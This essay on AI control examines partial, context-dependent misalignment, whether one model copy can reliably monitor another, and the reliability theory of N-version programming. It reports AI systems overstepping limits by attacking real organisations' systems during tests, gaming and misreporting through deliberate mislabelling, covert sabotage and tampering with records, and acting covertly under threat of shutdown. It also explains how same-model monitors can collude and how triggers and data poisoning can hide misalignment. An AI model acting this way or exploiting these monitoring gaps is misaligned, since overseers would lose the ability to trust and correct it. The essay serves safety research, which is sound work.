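# AI control when a model is misaligned only in some contexts

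## Total and partial misalignment, and why safeguards depend on the difference

AI control is a branch of AI safety that uses safeguards such as monitoring, limited permissions and human review to keep a model that may have bad goals from doing serious harm, even if it tries. People who work on it usually plan for a model that is hostile in every situation and clever enough to hide it. But a model might be hostile in a few situations and sincerely well behaved in all the others. Some safeguards that would be worthless against a model that is always hostile are useful against a partly hostile one. The most important is having one copy of a model check another.

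Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to speed up the program that controls who may log in to a company's servers. The agent reads the code and submits a change. Before the change goes into the shared codebase, a second copy of the same model reads it and either approves it or flags a problem. Developers already work in roughly this way. At Anthropic, one of its Claude models checks proposed code changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes this automatic check alongside human review.

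Now suppose the agent has hidden a back door in its change, a way past the login for anyone who knows about it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have seen leading models do comparable things in simulations, including changing code covertly and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. The second copy may fail to notice the back door. If it does notice, whether it reports the back door depends on whether it shares the goal that led the first copy to put it there.

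### Models, instances and contexts

A model of this kind is a very large neural network, stored as a file of numbers that training has adjusted until the network produces useful text and actions. Nobody writes its goals into the file. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built." Developers shape the training and then have to find out what it produced.

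An instance is one running copy of the model. A company can run thousands of instances from the same file at once, and they all have the same learned dispositions. Each has its own context, which is everything in front of it, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. The instance that wrote the login change has the engineer's request and an hour of its own work in its context. The reviewing instance has only the finished change and an instruction to look for faults, unless someone passes on more of the author's context. The reviewer is acting as a monitor, a model that reads another model's work and flags what looks harmful. Because the author and reviewer are the same model, it is called a same-model monitor.

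Anthropic more recently defined misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report. A computation is misaligned if it affects or could plausibly affect the output, and if a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's document setting out how the model should behave). A computation can meet this definition even if the output looks harmless.

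Scheming is more specific. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as pursuing misaligned goals while pretending to cooperate, so as to avoid being modified or deleted. Concealment helps a model pursue nearly any bad goal, which is why *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) calls scheming a convergent strategy. Scheming is therefore a concern even for people with no view on which bad goals a model might acquire.

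### Why control assumes the worst, and what that costs

Developers test models for bad goals, but a good schemer would pass. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that a model could decide it cannot risk getting caught. Such a model might do nothing bad for months, or only things that nobody would notice, so its clean record would not be evidence of good intentions. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models of that generation, but that is a judgement about the inside of a system that nobody can yet read reliably.

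Control does not require judging what the model wants. Its designers assume that the model wants to cause harm, will try to hide this and will choose when to act, and then ask whether the safeguards would hold. If they would, they should also hold against a model with the same abilities and milder aims. Because the argument relies on an estimate of the model's abilities rather than its goals, later discoveries about those goals would not change the conclusion.

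In the code review, if the author is a schemer in every context, so is the reviewer, because they are the same model. The reviewer may recognise the back door, see that it serves a goal they share, and approve the change without reporting it. This is collusion, and the two copies don't need to communicate if each can work out what the other would want. A designer who assumes this worst case therefore does not rely on a same-model monitor to catch deliberate harm, though it may still be good at finding accidental bugs. The usual substitutes are people and a trusted monitor, a model that its developers judge very unlikely to be scheming, generally because it is too weak to scheme well.

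The substitutes have serious drawbacks. A weaker monitor has to judge work it might not have been able to produce, and it may miss subtle flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic used the older Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview's internal traffic, and it reported that the gap in ability between the two models was larger than the gap between earlier releases. After automatic filtering, researchers read roughly 50 transcripts a week, although the company's staff used the model heavily for coding and data generation.

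Monitoring looked much the same by summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, lists Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as the monitors and again gives about 50 cases a week for human review, with some kinds of traffic sampled at well under one percent. By then Anthropic had an unreleased model that appeared to be stronger than its best Mythos model, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These reports give an idea of how far monitors can fall behind a developer's strongest model. The gap doesn't measure the effect of distrust alone, because a developer can have other reasons for monitoring with an older model, such as price.

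Human review also slows the work. Mythos Preview often worked on tasks that lasted hours or a whole day, and people at Anthropic reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases. If a person has to read every change, work can go no faster than people can read, and the queue grows as the agents improve. A same-model monitor would ease all of these problems, because it is as capable and as fast as the model that wrote the code, and a company can run as many copies as it has computers for. These advantages are the practical reason to ask whether the worst-case assumption is always necessary.

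### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

The April report describes two ways a model could be misaligned. In coherent misalignment, the model is what Anthropic calls "a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent", and misaligned computation plays a causal part in most of what it does. This agent may be careful enough that its behaviour doesn't reveal the misalignment in many situations. In context-dependent misalignment, the model is better described as several, perhaps many, sub-agents, at least one of which is misaligned. These sub-agents are patterns of behaviour that one network produces in response to different inputs. The misaligned one might appear only on rare and narrow kinds of input, and the model would actually be safe on the rest.

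Coherent misalignment is also called total or pervasive misalignment. "Pervasive" is the most exact of the three terms, because what matters for the code review is how widely the misalignment extends. Context-dependent misalignment is also called partial misalignment, and the feature of a context that brings it out is called the trigger.

Anthropic describes a spectrum that runs from fully coherent misalignment to a model that goes wrong on a single prompt, and even then only with low probability. Most real cases would fall in between. As a rough measure, the company proposes *f*, the fraction of all possible inputs that elicit misaligned computation. *f* is close to 1 for a fully pervasive schemer and close to 0 for a model with one obscure trigger.

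The measure's main virtue is that it counts computations. Two models might each misbehave visibly on one input in ten thousand, but on the other 9,999, one looks for a better opportunity to misbehave while the other works honestly. A count of bad acts would be the same for both, but *f* is near 1 for the schemer and about 0.0001 for the honest worker. Some experimental evidence supports taking this gap between output and computation seriously. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) examines models that reason in internal numerical states instead of words. In one condition, more than 91 percent of their outputs were moral, while their internal reasoning was distinct and misaligned.

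*f* has serious limits as a practical tool. Anthropic's definition assumes perfect interpretability, the ability to read exactly what a network is computing, which nobody has. Even with that ability, the company notes, it would not always be easy to decide whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned. Because *f* is a fraction of all possible inputs, it also gives every input the same weight. Suppose a model is misaligned only when it reviews security code. Security reviews are a minute share of all possible inputs, so *f* would be tiny, yet the model would be misaligned in every review of the login program. The choice of monitor should therefore depend on how often the model is misaligned on the inputs that the monitor will actually receive.

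Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour that appears only under certain conditions might also be careful and covert. The same report says the company sees no reason to expect this from misalignment that arises by accident and leaves no clear trace in training data, at least at current levels of capability, but the definition allows for it. In the code review, such an author would scheme as skilfully as a pervasive schemer while its trigger was present, and would hide the back door just as well. Partial misalignment could make the reviewer more honest, since a reviewer whose own context contains no trigger would not try to protect the back door, but it would still have to find it.

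Nobody has shown that a current model is pervasively misaligned. CSIS says it is unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting goal rather than a strategy they adopt in certain contexts.

### What partial misalignment is not

A schemer that behaves well when someone is watching is the hardest case to tell apart from partial misalignment, because it too behaves badly in some contexts and well in others. Anthropic's February report describes a model with context-dependent misalignment as one that takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and would neither further nor hide that goal in other situations. A schemer hides its goal everywhere, even where it behaves perfectly. If a copy of it is used as the reviewer, that copy is still working for the goal.

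Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is totally or partially misaligned. On *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, models scored near zero for misbehaviour when a scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity. This result is equally consistent with a partially misaligned model that misbehaves only when triggered by threats or opportunities, and a totally misaligned model that schemes but waits until it has something to gain.

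Mowshowitz raises this objection to Anthropic's August definitions, under which misalignment is context-dependent if it arises in conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss it. He points out that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested, or a situation where it has a lot to gain. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and suspects it may be more dangerous.

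He is right about the label, and the answer depends on what happens inside the model. If the model checks on every input whether anyone is watching, and does so to serve a hidden goal, then misaligned computation runs on every input and the model is pervasively misaligned by the April definition, whatever its test results. If nothing misaligned runs until signs of real use appear, the misalignment is technically partial. But a reviewer of real code changes is also in real use and will see the same signs as the author. The reviewer therefore gets no protection from the trigger, and for this purpose the misalignment might as well be pervasive.

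A coding agent that leaves a security hole because it misread the documentation does harm without having a misaligned goal, and a copy of the agent that overlooks the hole isn't concealing it. Anthropic's February report listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm, alongside persistent and occasional dangerous goals. Its April report excluded "honest mistakes" from the threat.

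Error and misalignment are distinct in principle but can be very hard to tell apart afterwards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an agent at the company deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitor was recording it. Error can also lead to misalignment later. Mowshowitz relays a point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model may end up with misaligned agents if it is merely careless in setting them up.

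Finally, a model can be slightly misaligned all the time. For example, it might always slightly overstate how well its tasks went. Its *f* would be close to 1, like that of the worst schemer, because *f* measures how widespread misalignment is but not how severe. Anthropic's August report deals with this by treating coherence, pervasiveness and severity as separate properties. It counts misalignment as severe if it could contribute to one of the company's risk pathways, which are described routes from a model's misaligned actions to severe harm. The three properties don't always occur together. Anthropic's researchers trained one model to be misaligned so that they could study it, and it behaved unacceptably in ways that varied between settings. They attributed this to a general tendency to misbehave, with no consistent goal behind it.

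A model with a mild but constant fault would be a slightly lenient reviewer, and a developer can discover that leniency by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewer lets through. A model with dangerous partial misalignment would review almost everything soundly, but its rare failures could be serious.

A developer who wants to replace the reviewer with a second copy therefore has to know when one copy can check another, which depends mainly on whether the two would fail independently. The developer also has to know which kinds of collusion partial misalignment rules out. And since nobody can measure *f*, the developer has to decide whether it is safe to rely on the misalignment being partial at all.

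## Evidence that models misbehave in some contexts and not in others

Researchers can make a partly misaligned model fairly easily, and developers may make one by accident. This line of work began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called finetuning, on programming tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. The finetuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many other kinds.

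*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o finetuned on coding tasks gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the prompt's wording resembled those tasks.

In another 2025 experiment by Betley's group, a model misbehaved almost only when the prompt contained a particular formatting instruction. The group trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler (for example, that his favourite composer was Wagner), mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer in an unusual format. Without that instruction, the trained model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. With it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. The instruction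 had no moral content, so nobody reading the prompt would have guessed its effect.

### Why chat training can leave agentic behaviour alone

Anthropic researchers found a similar split under conditions much closer to commercial training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published a study of what they called natural emergent misalignment. Their models had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, and had become misaligned more generally as a result. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts, rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but as much as 70 percent of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a job. A developer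 who tested only conversations would have missed this remaining misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues coined the term "context-dependent misalignment" for the result.

Training scores a model's outputs and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a network can fit bad examples by shifting its behaviour everywhere or by learning a tendency tied to a feature the examples share, such as a code template. It often does some of both.

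Suppose the developer now adds safety training on chats. Training corrects the general tendency because that tendency produces bad answers in chats. The tendency tied to code produces no bad answers there, so training has little to correct. When the model later receives input resembling a code template, the old behaviour returns and is as broad as before. The triggered models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

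Dubiński and colleagues tested whether adding good examples to the training data can hide misalignment without removing it. They wrote 3,000 fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient and 3,000 harmless recipes without fish, then trained models on mixtures of the two. If every recipe were poisonous, training would not push a model to treat fish differently, but in a mixture, fish distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. A version of GPT-4o trained on 20 percent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions. With the same questions set at sea, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time to a user who asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

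The rates were higher with insecure code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of Betley's insecure code and helpful chats. Even when the code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the helpful chats were enough to hide the problem on ordinary questions, where fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25 percent. Training on only 20 percent insecure code was enough to produce a rate of 22.3 percent with the same instruction.

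The order of training mattered. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code first and on 10,000 helpful chats afterwards, the misalignment rate under the Python instruction was only 0.41 percent. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, but much of the chats' effect had clearly carried over to the coding context. This is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent that persisted in MacDiarmid's agentic tests, unless the similarity between contexts matters. A chat question formatted as code is much more similar to an ordinary chat than a long task with tools is.

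Inoculation prompting, a remedy that Anthropic uses in its own training, has a related weakness. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to misbehave more generally. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. In Dubiński and colleagues' smaller experiments, the instruction became a trigger. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave the name Hitler with that instruction and almost never without it. Some also gave it often when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

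These are small experiments with supervised finetuning, in which a model copies example answers, and Dubiński and colleagues call the setting a toy one. The experiments did not test full reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Anthropic's training uses the model's own answers and includes written reasoning, and both should help. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the inoculation instruction triggered misalignment 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it learned from another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, but neither change brought the rate to zero.

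This can happen even when developers are careful. Training data come from many teams and suppliers, each with its own formats. Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who trace unintended behaviour in frontier models to such differences. Anthropic's February report describes a mild case in Claude Opus 4.6, which was sometimes too eager and took risky steps without asking permission. Better instructions reduced this when the model was writing code, but not when it was operating a computer through the screen.

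### Simulated workplaces

Finetuning experiments show that partial misalignment is possible, but they use models deliberately trained on bad data. For models that companies offer, the most detailed recent evidence comes from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed models from six developers in fictional jobs, where an automated auditor played the colleagues and simulated the computer systems. The researchers searched for situations that brought out bad behaviour, then ran three of them 20 times on each model.

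In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model, and its managers overrule it. The researchers counted cases of covert sabotage, in which the agent secretly changed the work and presented it as legitimate. In the second, a founder closing his company asks for help with the paperwork, and the files show a suspicious payment to him. The researchers counted changes to company records that could hide the evidence. In the third, an assistant at an AI company finds signs that the company is misreporting a safety result. The researchers counted runs in which the assistant sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

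| Model | Covert sabotage | Record tampering | Outside disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not run | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
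| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Runs out of 20 in which each model showed the behaviour, from Lynch and colleagues.*

The models rank quite differently from column to column. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one to sabotage the experiment covertly with any regularity. DeepSeek V4 never did so, but it tampered with records every time, far more often than Gemini. A developer can infer little about how a model will behave in one of these jobs from how it behaves in another.

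The fraud case fits partial misalignment least well, because the models were following a user's harmful request, and Lynch and colleagues think the models mostly failed to notice the harm. The sabotage case fits better, because the agent understood its instructions but acted against them on an objection of its own. Many other models also interfered with that experiment, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs, but they told the team what they had done.

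The cleanest evidence comes from a fourth study, which varied a single sentence in the prompt. Models were asked to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, for instance to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the prompt said this about the "compliant" label instead, its error rate was 16.7 percent. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 percent to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence must account for most of the errors. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong between about 1 and 14 percent of the time, though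 the refusals all came from a Claude model and may have involved values that Claude models are especially inclined to protect.

Researchers can easily define a trigger too narrowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted covertly in a simulated cybersecurity job and in a scenario where its operator was shutting it down. Like the sabotage case, both involved a conflict between the model and the people in charge, which can arise in almost any job. A model's behavior can also vary within a single context. Across runs of the same fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder, sometimes refused, and sometimes secretly warned the investors.

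None of these figures estimates how often models misbehave in real use. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so a low score may only mean that they didn't find a scenario that would make that model misbehave. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that the suspicion affected its behavior.

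### Four incidents on real systems

In 2026, several Claude models did harm outside the tests they were meant to be taking. These incidents matter because a simulation can't establish what a model would do to real people. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, after checking about 141,000 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. On 9 September it published an alignment assessment of all four, which investigated whether the models' behaviour was misaligned.

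The models were an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security test in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names it as the firm Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of the seven runs, and each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

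After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and related work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This doesn't show a failure rate of four in 481 million, because the search looked for misconduct that reached the internet, and most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity for that. The second stage also relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, and the reliability of that kind of check is in question here.

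Anthropic's first explanation was the configuration error. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a model that has been told everything is simulated might reasonably mistake a real company for part of the simulation. The exercises had other faults too. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. The research model's target shut down partway through, leaving the model no legitimate way to finish. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for that didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where its target shut down and gave it a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns every time.

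In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim that the models had simply been mistaken. It now thinks they showed two forms of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness. The case is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each output the model had seen during the incident, on its own, to a fresh instance of Mythos 5. The fresh instances judged 79 percent of these outputs to be signs of a real system, while the original instance had clearly recognised only about 1 percent as real. The model was able to read the evidence correctly, but many hours of work on the task had created a context in which it mostly failed to do so.

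Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the moment before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45 percent of runs with or without the stronger signs. Only an outright statement that the system was live and public reliably stopped it from doing so.

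Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23 percent, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. An instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The two explanations are compatible. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, and the misalignment explains why they continued after they had good reason to stop. A separate incident supports the second explanation. In July 2026, Mythos 5 again acted against real people's systems during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This time the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),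 so its access was not the result of a configuration error. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

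The misbehaviour may be triggered by tasks that the model can't complete by permitted means, which coding agents often encounter. Anthropic argues that it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own follow-up tests suggest that other tasks can trigger it too. It built simulated coding jobs, unrelated to security, that a model could not finish without pushing past the limits of its environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs and the newer Opus 5 in 15 percent, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. In October, Anthropic also disclosed unauthorised actions in tests that had nothing to do with hacking. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph was taken when it used access tokens it had come across to request data from a government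 map server.

Anthropic found no single cause, but its findings fit the earlier account of training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program was only simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution. The final training run also left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic now considers this omission a mistake. When it trained a comparison version with more of these exercises, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

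These incidents fit partial misalignment less well than the finetuning experiments do. Nobody found a goal beyond finishing the exercise, so the fault looks more like a disposition to finish whatever the consequences than a separate goal that becomes active in some contexts. The fault still depends on the context, and a second instance without that context often gave a more accurate assessment of the situation.

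### Why a hidden pervasive goal remains possible

A model observed misbehaving only in some contexts could still have a goal that it pursues everywhere and hides well. The finetuning experiments have an advantage because the researchers knew what they had put into the training data and could compare the finetuned model with one that had not been finetuned. But the experiments mostly measured the models' answers, and nobody outside a laboratory has a list of the bad examples in a commercial model's training data.

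The four incidents are some evidence that the model was not a careful schemer. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between instances. A model hiding its misalignment would have had good reason not to spend hours attacking strangers' systems, since its developer keeps the transcripts. But a schemer that believed it was in an exercise might have expected its behaviour to pass for excessive zeal.

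Some good behaviour also seems to depend on who appears to be watching. Lynch and colleagues mention a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation, it resorted to blackmail about 7 percent of the time. Mythos 5, asked partway through its incident whether it might be doing real harm, admitted the possibility in 13 percent of replies, and in 27 percent when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the answer. Anthropic considers this second effect small. Neither result establishes that the model involved was scheming, though a scheming model would produce differences of the same kind.

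The same doubt applies to the improvement in newer models. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic therefore needed more than a record of Opus 4.6's behaviour to argue that the model had no pervasive dangerous goal. In February, it also argued that its training gave models little incentive to acquire such a goal, and that a model that still got dates wrong and accidentally deleted files was probably too unreliable to hide one across so many tests. That last argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes.

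## When one copy of a model can check another

According to Anthropic's April report, agents that misbehave only very infrequently can help to audit or supervise others, provided that their alignment failures are independent. Independence matters because a reviewer that is honest almost all the time may still fail exactly when the agent it is reviewing is dishonest, which is when a developer needs the reviewer to be honest.

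Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose a model is misaligned in one review out of a thousand, and its copies plant a thousand back doors. If reviewers fail independently of authors, misaligned reviewers will review roughly one of those back doors. But if whatever corrupts the author also corrupts the reviewer, misaligned reviewers may review all thousand, even though the model is misaligned no more often than in the first case.

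The instance that wrote the work and the instance that reviews it are the same network, so most of their independence has to come from differences in what they read. A little also comes from chance, because a model picks its words partly at random and two instances can respond differently to the same prompt.

### How often two copies fail together

Software engineers worked on a very similar problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems used N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and uses the majority answer. Duplicated hardware is reliable because parts tend to wear out at different times, but programs fail because people make mistakes, and people working separately can make the same mistake.

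Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula. Let x be an input, and let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on x if somebody picks the program at random from all those that programmers might have written. For a given x, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system will meet in use gives:

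P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and the variance Var(θ) measures how much θ differs from one input to another. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]² alone. A variance is never negative, so programs from the same pool fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same on essentially every input.

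Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40 percent chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60 percent chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected if their results were independent. The results are correlated because both coins are under the same condition, even though neither coin influences the other.

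For copies of a model, θ(x) becomes the chance that an instance misbehaves on input x, and the formula holds for any two instances that receive the same input. The table compares two models that each misbehave in one percent of their work.

| | Misbehaves 1% of the time on every input | Always misbehaves on 1% of inputs, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of misbehaviour | 1% | 1% |
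| Var(θ) | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Two copies misbehave together | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that the second copy misbehaves if the first has | 1% | 100% |

A partly misaligned model with a sharp trigger belongs in the right-hand column. This is awkward for Anthropic's condition, because being confined to a few contexts makes partial misalignment seem mild but also makes copies fail together when they share one of those contexts. Real triggers are usually less reliable than the one in the table. Even with the formatting instruction present, the GPT-4.1 model finetuned on the Hitler data gave that name only 31 percent of the time. A second copy with the same prompt would have done so about as often, no matter how rare the instruction was among prompts in general.

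A low average failure rate therefore doesn't establish independence, as Eckhardt and Lee show with a hypothetical pool of programs. The programs failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with the failures concentrated on about one percent of inputs. A majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas it would have fallen more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. On any input where more than half the pool fails, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Similarly, if every copy of a model covers up whenever the trigger is present, using ten copies as reviewers won't stop the back door from being approved.

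### Experiments with separately written programs

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how θ varies in practice. Knight and Leveson (1986) supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program independently to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

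Even so, on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not equivalent in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the students can't simply have learned these faults from the same teachers.

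Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not say that N-version programming was useless. Its proponents attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused some critics of misdescribing the experiment.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many agents computed the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using agents from different companies did not guarantee different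 failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and trios that took a majority vote failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the single-program total, and a vote easily corrects failures that the other programs don't share. The worst trios still failed 419 times, which can only happen when at least two members fail together.

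Testing can make this problem worse even as it improves each program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging raises the reliability of individual versions but may reduce the diversity between them. Safety training could have a similar effect on a model. Suppose a model misbehaves at random on half a percent of inputs and always misbehaves on another half a percent that contain a trigger. If one copy misbehaves, a second copy given the same input will do so about half the time. Now suppose training removes the random lapses, which are easy to find because they occur on all kinds of input, but misses the trigger. The model will misbehave half as often, but whenever one copy misbehaves, the other will too.

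Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. A developer would face the same difficulty in trying to show by direct measurement that an author and its reviewer fail together less than once in a hundred million changes. The developer would need several hundred million realistic reviews before the claim had much support.

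### What the reviewer reads

The author and the reviewer don't have to receive the same input, however, and this is where the case for same-model monitoring is strongest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs that teams deliberately develop by different methods, and showed that using diverse methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so there are two functions, θ₁ and θ₂, and a covariance replaces the variance:

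P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if each method is strong where the other is weak. So two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is impossible on average for two programs from the same pool.

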